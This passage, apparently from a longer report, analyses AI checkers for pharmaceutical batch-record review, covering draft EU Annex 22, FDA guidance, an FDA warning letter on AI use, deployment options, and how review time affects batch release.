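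### Supervising the people who supervise the model

The draft would let a company test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision. In return, the company would have to describe that person's responsibility, monitor their training and consistency, and keep records. For some processes, this could mean reviewing every output.

This may be harder than it sounds. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari says that most teams have far more practice in testing software than in showing that a person reviews consistently. Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool rated the risk of deviations and whose quality team approved each rating. The ratings looked reasonable until someone compared the sites and noticed that one never had a deviation rated high-risk. The model had learned from a site that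 made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When a report lacked familiar words such as "sterile", the model rated the event as low or medium risk, even though some of those events should have been rated high.

The same could happen with a record checker. If packets from three manufacturers produce about eight flags per hundred pages and packets from a fourth produce one, the fourth may keep excellent records, or the checker may be misreading its forms. To find out which, someone would have to compare the manufacturers and then read some of the unflagged pages, because judging flags one at a time wouldn't show the difference.

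Bhandari's client had a rating for every deviation, and a person could have disputed it. But when a checker misses a fault, there is no output to review. Enveda's staff decide on every flag, so they would satisfy a literal reading of the clause without seeing the missed fault.

### The dispute over banning language models

Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November 2026. Regulators had received about 1,300 comments, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) expected a final document by the end of the year. Drapeau describes the target only as handing a final text to the European Commission in the fourth quarter, so companies could wait longer for the annex to take effect.

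Regulators may not keep the ban on language models in critical uses. GMP Publishing's *European GMP regulations*, which covers a talk by an EMA official, reports that many respondents opposed a ban on any particular technology. They wanted the rules to depend on what the model does and how much harm an error could cause. ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers, argued that the ban would hold back innovation. It asked regulators to allow language models even in critical uses if companies evaluate them rigorously and keep them under control.

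Industry's argument is fairly strong for reading records. The existing process is far from perfect, and a ban could force a company to keep it even if software and people together would miss fewer faults. GMP already allows for variable performance. Pharmaceutical Online's *Controls For Retrieval-Augmented Generation In GxP* gives the example of visual inspection, in which people look for defective products and don't always agree. Companies train, test and monitor these inspectors, but nobody demands identical answers from them.

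Drapeau proposes testing a person and a model together, as a pair. The precedent is a test for factories that fill sterile drugs, in which operators run the whole process with a nutrient liquid in place of the drug. If microbes grow in the vials, the factory fails, whether the room or an operator's technique was to blame. For record review, a company could give a trained adjudicator and a particular version of the checker a packet with planted faults, then count the faults the pair missed. A new version of the checker would require a new test. The main advantage of this test over judging the quality of individual flags is that it would also cover the unflagged pages.

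Regulators have reasons to hesitate. EMA held a workshop on possible safeguards in June and July 2026, and the page announcing it, *Good manufacturing practice*, lists the questions for the experts. Several are about errors that are hard to detect but could seriously harm a patient. Others are about safeguards that stop working after the model changes, or that run on a supplier's computers outside the manufacturer's control. EMA also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of safeguards and human oversight would be enough.

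Record review fits that description uncomfortably well, since a missed fault goes unnoticed until somebody reads the page or a patient is harmed. The comparison with human reviewers is also limited, because a careless reviewer affects only one company's records. If a hundred companies use the same model and it tends to read a smudged 66 as 60, they may all miss the same kind of fault.

The two sides aren't as far apart as the draft suggests. In notes from a February 2026 meeting with industry, EMA (2026) recorded that regulation needs to allow responsible innovation without administrative burdens that could hinder it. The workshop page describes the safeguards as part of a proposed risk-based approach. Drapeau reads the workshop as a sign that regulators are reconsidering the ban, which seems right, though EMA hasn't committed to lifting it.

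### The FDA's approach

The FDA has not proposed a similar ban. In January 2025, it published draft guidance on AI that produces information to support regulatory decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. The draft sets out seven steps, from defining the question and the model's exact role to deciding whether the model is good enough for that role. A company needs more evidence when the model has more influence on a decision and when a wrong decision would be more serious.

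One of the draft's examples is an AI system that uses images to check how full each vial of an injected drug is. The manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from every batch before release, so it doesn't depend on the AI system alone and the system has less influence.

The guidance excludes drug discovery. It also excludes uses that only make a company more efficient, such as drafting a regulatory submission, provided they don't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. That condition matters for both of Enveda's projects. A wrong dose in a brochure could harm someone, so drafting one may not qualify for the exclusion, even though it sounds like an efficiency use. The checker's flags normally stay inside the company, so the guidance may not apply to them directly. But a fault the checker misses can affect the quality of the drug, so Enveda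 couldn't safely rely on the exclusion there either. The GMP rules apply whether or not the guidance does.

Commentators disagree about whether the guidance requires validation. DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) cites it as requiring companies to validate AI used in regulated work and include the documentation in their quality systems. Drapeau argues that it instead calls for evidence that a model is credible for one defined purpose. Both readings would require a company to state what a record checker is for and show that it does that job, so for such a tool they differ less than they seem to. Part 11 requires validation of any system it applies to, whatever the guidance calls its own procedure.

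In January 2026, the FDA and EMA jointly published ten principles for good AI practice in drug development. They call for a clearly defined use, an assessment that matches the risk, and attention to the model throughout its life. They are too general to determine how many faults a record checker may miss. In June, officials from both agencies said that international collaboration was influencing their AI policies, as RAPS's *DIA* reported from an industry conference in Philadelphia.

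### A warning letter about AI

The FDA's warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, dated 2 April 2026, is the clearest sign of how the agency applies its existing rules to AI. It concerned a company that used AI to run its drug manufacturing. Earlier warning letters that involved AI dealt with whether an AI system was itself a medical device, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026).

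Purolea had used AI agents to write product specifications, procedures and master records without adequately reviewing the documents. It had also sold drugs without first showing, as the law requires, that its production process worked reliably. When inspectors pointed this out, the owner replied that the AI agent had never mentioned the requirement. The FDA told Purolea that if it resumed production, an authorized person in its quality unit would have to review and clear any AI output the company used for GMP work.

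Purolea is an extreme case. Inspectors also found insects and filth in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. Its quality unit had failed to review batch records before release, but the FDA listed that as a separate violation and didn't attribute it to AI. So the letter doesn't directly address software that reads completed batch records. *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes an attorney who thinks the letter doesn't mean the agency opposes AI, and DLA Piper agrees that the FDA permits AI as an aid in GMP work.

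Enveda's staff review what the software produces, which separates its arrangement from Purolea's on the point that mattered most to the FDA. But the FDA required the quality unit to clear the output, and the people Enveda wants to relieve of paperwork are its manufacturing chemists. A chemist may be the best person to judge whether a high yield is plausible, but the quality unit still has to review the record and approve the batch.

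### Three ways to use a checker

A company could use the checker as a second reader after a full human review, as a first reader whose flags people adjudicate, or as a replacement for human reading. A wrong decision is equally serious in all three cases, because a bad batch could reach patients. The checker's influence on the decision is what changes:

| Use | Who reads the unflagged pages | Position under the rules | Main evidence needed |
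|---|---|---|---|
| Second reader | People, before they see any flags | Acceptable in the US; probably non-critical under draft Annex 22 | The human review hasn't become less careful |
| First reader | Nobody, apart from spot checks | Possible in the US if the company can justify it; probably critical under draft Annex 22 | The checker and its adjudicators miss no more than a full human review |
| Replacement | Nobody | Conflicts with the quality unit's duty in the US; prohibited by draft Annex 22 | Very high recall for every kind of fault |

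**As a second reader**, the checker can only add to what people have found, so the company can justify releasing a batch without relying on the software. Modest testing should be enough if people must finish and sign their own review before they open the list of flags. Otherwise, automation bias could weaken the human review that makes this use safe. The Enveda test was close to this arrangement, since people had read the same pages. But a company that works this way doesn't save any time.

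**As a first reader**, the checker decides which pages people look at, and the 89% saving depends on this. Section 211.192 doesn't expressly forbid this use, but the quality unit has to be able to defend its approval of records it has mostly not read. The company would need tests with planted faults, a fixed version of the model, a permanent record of every decision and regular spot checks of unflagged pages. If EMA keeps the ban, a company whose drug must meet EU rules should expect inspectors to object. Even if EMA drops the ban, the company would probably still need much the same evidence.

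**As a replacement**, the checker would read the record and settle its own flags, and a person would at most sign the result. This is hard to reconcile with the FDA's demand that the quality unit review and clear AI output, because signing without looking at anything isn't a review. The evidence would also have to be much stronger, because no adjudicator would notice when the checker dismissed a real problem. To show recall of at least 99% for a single kind of fault, a checker would have to find about 370 planted examples without missing one. The gain would be small, at most the three hours that Enveda's timed run took.

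A company that wants the large time saving could start by using the checker as a second reader and collecting evidence. The company would learn from each packet what the people missed and what the checker missed, and this would take about three extra hours. Twenty packets like Enveda's would yield around 360 known issues for 60 extra hours of work, although common faults would be heavily overrepresented and the company would still have to plant the rare ones. A small firm might need years to produce twenty packets, and its supplier would probably have replaced the model several times by then. The firm could keep the old packets and test every new version of the checker on them.

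## What faster review changes in drug production

The checker saved Enveda about 23 hours of labour on one packet of records, but that doesn't mean the drug reached patients any sooner. A finished batch can sit in quarantine for weeks, and the wait for someone to review its record is only one of the reasons.

### From the last drum to release

After production ends, the manufacturer quarantines the batch and sends samples to a laboratory. In the US, a company can't release a finished drug until tests confirm the identity and strength of each active ingredient. BioProcess International's *Avoiding errors with the batch release process* lists the lack of such tests as a common reason for recalls.

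Some of these tests take a few minutes on an instrument, but tests for microbes take days because the microbes need time to grow. Under the US Pharmacopeia, the official collection of test standards, laboratories incubate plates for five to seven days to count yeasts and moulds in tablets. The sterility test for an injected drug takes 14 days. Samples may also queue before anyone tests them. Vector Consulting's *Measurement conflict in Pharma labs* describes backlogs that grow when instruments break down, staff are absent or urgent samples jump ahead.

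The manufacturer's quality unit usually reviews the batch record while the laboratory works. According to a promotional article in APR (2022), this review took a team of five 40 hours at one large manufacturer before the company adopted digital tools. That could have been done in a day if 40 hours was the team's total, but it took a week if each person spent 40 hours. With the new tools, according to the same article, the review took one person one minute, which is too short to read much of the record.

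The manufacturer then has to answer the sponsor's comments and sometimes find an operator who is on leave or on the night shift. Any serious departure from the instructions also needs an investigation. Many companies give themselves 30 days to close one, and hard cases take longer. Health Data Management's *Fujifilm uses AI to help investigate manufacturing deviations* (2026) points out that a company can make a batch without being able to release it, because an open deviation can hold it up until the quality staff finish their work.

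| Step | Published or customary duration | Kind of time | What the batch may wait for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests | 5–7 days for yeasts and moulds | Calendar | A free instrument, then growth |
| Manufacturer's review | 40 hours for a team of five | Labour | A free reviewer, missing pages |
| Sponsor's review | Almost 26 hours for four reviewers | Labour | The manufacturer's copy, a free reviewer |
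| Investigation of a deviation | 30 days, a common target | Calendar | Evidence, repeat tests |
| Corrections and the release decision | Rarely published | Both | Replies, signatures |

These durations can't be added into a total, because they come from different companies and some steps overlap. The consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal, which built the keyword search tool mentioned earlier, gives a rough figure for the whole path. Its client, a German drug company that uses outside manufacturers, had six people searching scanned records, often hundreds of pages long. The firm says the tool cut the time to market for critical products "from weeks to days" and helped clear a backlog that had delayed about €2 million in revenue, which would mean that reading the records had been holding up those batches.

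### Hours of labour and days on the calendar

Take two invented batches that each wait 40 days for release. For one, the sponsor's review accounts for two of the days. For the other it accounts for 20, mostly because the record lies in a queue. Assume that an 89% cut in labour shortens the whole review period by 89%:

| | Review takes 2 days | Review takes 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| Days saved | 1.8 | 17.8 |
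| New time to release | 38.2 days | 22.2 days |
| Reduction in time to release | 4% | 45% |

The labour saving could be the same 23 hours in both cases, so a company that wants its drug sooner needs to know where its batches wait before it buys anything.

Even the 45% assumes that nothing else is running at the same time. Say the laboratory needs 25 days, while the manufacturer's review (10 days) and the sponsor's review (20 days) follow one another alongside the tests. Corrections and the release decision take another 10 days. The time to release is

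max(25, 10 + 20) + 10 = 40 days

With the checker, the sponsor's review takes 2.2 days, and the time to release becomes

max(25, 10 + 2.2) + 10 = 35 days

The review is still 17.8 days shorter, but the batch goes out only five days earlier, because it now waits for the laboratory.

AstraZeneca also reported a larger time saving on a single task than across a whole plant. BioSpace's *Drugmakers Hail Early Wins in AI-Driven Transformation of Manufacturing* reports that computer models of the company's processes cut the time for planning how to dispense raw materials by 90%. At a plant in China, the company credited more than 30 digital tools and AI systems with a 44% fall in lead time. The figures may come from different sites, so they don't show how much the planning tool alone affected lead time.

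Why would 26 hours of reading ever take 20 days? In a busy department, the answer is usually the queue. If one person reviews every packet, and packets arrive at random and vary in length, a standard formula gives the average time from arrival to completion:

days in review = *d* ÷ (1 − *d* ÷ *a*)

Here *d* is the days of work per packet and *a* is the average number of days between packets. A 26-hour packet takes 3.25 working days. If a new one arrives every four days on average, the average packet spends about 17 working days in review, most of them waiting. At three hours per packet, the wait almost disappears and the average time in review falls by 98%, to less than half a day. This is a larger cut than the 89% cut in labour.

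An 89% cut in review labour can shorten the review period by almost nothing or by more than 89%. The large reduction occurs only when the reviewer is close to overloaded, as when a packet arrives every four working days. That is about 65 packets a year, far more than a firm with a few drugs in early trials is likely to produce. At a firm that small, a packet is more likely to wait because the reviewer is busy with other work, though a three-hour review is at least easier to fit in between meetings than a 26-hour one.

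Shorter waits also mean fewer batches in the warehouse, a benefit that BioPharm International's *Streamlining batch record review and approval* stresses. The average number waiting equals the number finished per day times the days each one waits. A factory that finishes a batch every two days has 20 in quarantine if each waits 40 days, and about 11 if each waits 22.2 days. De Lorenzo, in *Manufacturers can streamline and speed the batch release process*, says the cost of holding stock could fall by up to 25%, though the article promotes release software.

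For a trial drug, the release date matters more than the money tied up in stock. The drug's shelf life runs down in quarantine, so an earlier release leaves more usable time for the trial. But the first patient won't start any sooner if the hospitals haven't signed their contracts yet.

### A chemist's week

The chemist in the earlier example spends 75% of the week on paperwork, and a third of that paperwork is record review. An 89% cut in review time would free about nine hours, or 22% of the week.

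Enveda's test suggests that the third figure, 22%, is too high, at least as an average over a year. If the four reviewers shared the packet equally, the checker saved each of them just under six hours. To save nine hours each per week, they would need about 80 such packets a year, and a company with three drugs in human testing can't have nearly that many. With six packets a year, each reviewer would save about 35 hours, or under 2% of the working year. The 22% might be right for the weeks just after a production campaign, when the records arrive.

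Large manufacturers have much more to gain. Agarwal, Bendre and Rojkova (2026), at the software company MasterControl, write that drug manufacturers produce thousands of batch records a year, that a record often exceeds 100 pages, and that the work of digitizing and checking records grows in proportion to how many there are. If a company reviewed 2,000 records a year at five hours each, the work would take 10,000 hours, or five to six full-time people. An 89% cut in review time would free about five of them.

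Roche staff expected a smaller time saving from their own project. Peng (2024) estimated a saving of 30–50% on manual reviews and investigations of deviations, which would free two or three people in the same example. The estimate is two years old, and one would expect it to be lower because it includes investigations, where a person may have to inspect equipment or wait for a test.

### Where the saved hours could go

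The best use of the time saved may be to check records earlier. A company that needs 26 hours to review a packet will wait until the packet is complete. If the review takes three hours, the manufacturer could send each day's pages in the evening and the sponsor could run the checker overnight. The damp powder recorded on the invented page would probably still be in its drums the next morning, and the manufacturer could dry it again. A month later, it might be in tablets. A missing signature is also easier to resolve while the witness still remembers the weighing.

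Reviewers could also handle more batches. On the test's figures, the same staff could review almost nine times as many packets, although the quality unit must still do its own legally required review and everyone's other work would take as long as before. A small sponsor might instead hire consultants for fewer hours and use them only for questions its own staff can't answer.

Several things could reduce the time saved. For example, if each of the seven extra issues in Enveda's packet took two hours to resolve, that would use 14 of the 23 hours saved, leaving the chemists with a net saving of nine hours.

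The release date depends more on the slowest issue to resolve than on the number of issues. The manufacturer can answer 18 questions in a single letter about as soon as it can answer 11. But if one of the extra seven leads to a 30-day investigation, the better review may make the batch go out later than it would have without the checker.

Slow replies from the manufacturer limit how quickly the process can finish. If the manufacturer takes five working days to answer each letter and the record goes through three rounds, the batch waits 15 working days for replies, however fast the sponsor reads. Asking better questions in the first letter would help more than saving another hour of review.

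Testing the software takes time too. An executive at Moderna told BioSpace that AI in drug manufacturing needs "continuous validation", as well as control of model versions and a log of changes. If that work took 200 hours a year, it would cancel out the time saved on nearly nine packets. A firm with six packets a year would then spend more hours on the software than it saved, and would have to justify using it by the faults it finds.

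Managers also lose a useful warning sign. In O'Connell's *The Human Role In An AI-Dominated Pharma Landscape*, the consultant Brice Dreamer advises site leaders to investigate a sudden fall in review time, since it can mean that reviewers have stopped checking. A company that introduces checking software wants review time to fall, so its managers can't tell from the fall alone whether the software is working well or the staff have become careless.

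### AI in other companies' quality work

Other drugmakers have concentrated on deviations, which can hold up a batch for a long time. In August 2025, BioSpace reported that Biogen saw automated investigation of their causes as one of its biggest near-term opportunities for AI. Sanofi was already using AI on deviations and said it had "reduced closure time for minor deviations drastically", but it gave no number, and minor deviations are the least likely to keep a batch in quarantine. BioSpace's *Drug Manufacturers See Long-Term Opportunity in Climbing AI Use* lists control of the entire production process and fully automated filling of drug containers as longer-term goals for Biogen.

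Bristol Myers Squibb announced an agreement with Anthropic on 20 May 2026 to deploy Claude across its global operations. PharmTech's *BMS-Anthropic Signals AI Move in Drug Manufacturing Quality Systems* (2026) reports that the company intends to use Claude for root-cause investigations, records of corrective and preventive action, and batch release decisions. These are still plans, but they would bring Claude closer to the release decision than Enveda's checker, which flags problems in the record. 日本時事新聞's account of Anthropic's October post describes the work with Bristol Myers Squibb as concerning clinical trials and includes no results from the company's factories.

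Contract manufacturers have started using AI too. FUJIFILM Biotechnologies uses generative AI to help write consistent deviation reports, search roughly two decades of past cases and propose causes for people to investigate. Its chief digital and information officer, Mike Tomasco, described the system in Las Vegas in November 2026 but gave no measured saving or error rate. In Tyer (2026), *AI and the digitalisation of pharma manufacturing*, executives from Fujifilm, Thermo Fisher and Recipharm also discussed how contract manufacturers use AI.

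The available figures come mostly from consultants and trainers. In PharmTech's *Manufacturing Intelligence Episode 1* (2026), Rick Jaenisch of the training organisation OpenBiopharma estimates that AI saves one to four hours per deviation report. He warns that careless AI drafts can add more time for the reviewer than they save the writer. McKinsey's *Gen AI* cites case studies in which companies closed deviations 40% faster, and estimates that handling deviations and the resulting corrective action takes 4–6% of a manufacturing site's resources.

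A 40% cut in investigation time can bring a batch's release forward by more than an 89% cut in review time. If the investigation takes 20 of the batch's 40 days and the sponsor's review takes two, the first cut saves eight days and the second saves about 1.8.

McKinsey also advises companies to use generative AI sparingly in batch release, because the numbers have to be right. That worry is reasonable for a language model that does the calculations itself, but it applies less to a checker that leaves them to ordinary code.

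### Reusing Enveda's checker

Wee made the appeal to other developers on 18 November 2026, three weeks after Anthropic's post. Enveda shared its work because other teams face many of the same laborious reviews, Wee said, according to Health Data Management. The public example could save other companies some of the work of designing a checker, but they would still have to adapt it to their own records.

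Each manufacturing site has its own forms, abbreviations and procedures, and some differences are easy to miss. A German operator may write 0,7% for 0.7% and 1.250 kg for 1,250 kg, and 03/04 means 3 April in Germany but 4 March in the US. A checker that misreads the date might report that an operator used a raw material a month before the laboratory approved it. Alvarez & Marsal's client needed its tool to handle both German and English, and a sponsor with factories in several countries would need the same.

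Checking the records of a new product requires new limits and sometimes a different definition of a fault. For a pill made by chemical synthesis, the checker can compare the yield with the maximum the chemistry allows. Antibodies come from living cells, so there is no such maximum, and the expected range has to come from earlier batches. Injected drugs also need checks that a pill's record doesn't contain, such as whether the sterilizing filter passed its test after use.

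Formats cause problems even when the records are electronic. A printout may show only the final value of each entry. If an operator typed 0.7% and later changed it to 0.4%, the first value and the reason for the change are in the audit trail, so the checker needs that file as well. Agarwal and colleagues say that existing tools either lack knowledge of drug manufacturing or expect standardized digital input. Their system converts mixed records into a common structure. If such a conversion is accurate, a company could keep most of its checking rules when the form changes.

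The company also has to connect the checker to its own document system with read-only access, and make sure its contracts allow it to send a manufacturer's confidential procedures to an AI provider. The company should then test the adapted version on its own records after planting errors in them.

Wee spoke at The CDMO Forum, which is named after contract development and manufacturing organizations. These firms might benefit more from a checker than sponsors do. A manufacturer could run it before sending the record, while the operators are nearby and the batch is still on site. The sponsor would receive a cleaner record and have fewer questions, which could save a round of letters. If both firms ran the same checker, the second run would add less protection because it would tend to miss the same faults. The firms would also have to agree on who follows up each flag. In its guidance, the FDA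 already expects their quality agreement to set out how they report, investigate, document and resolve deviations, so the agreement is the natural place to record who is responsible.
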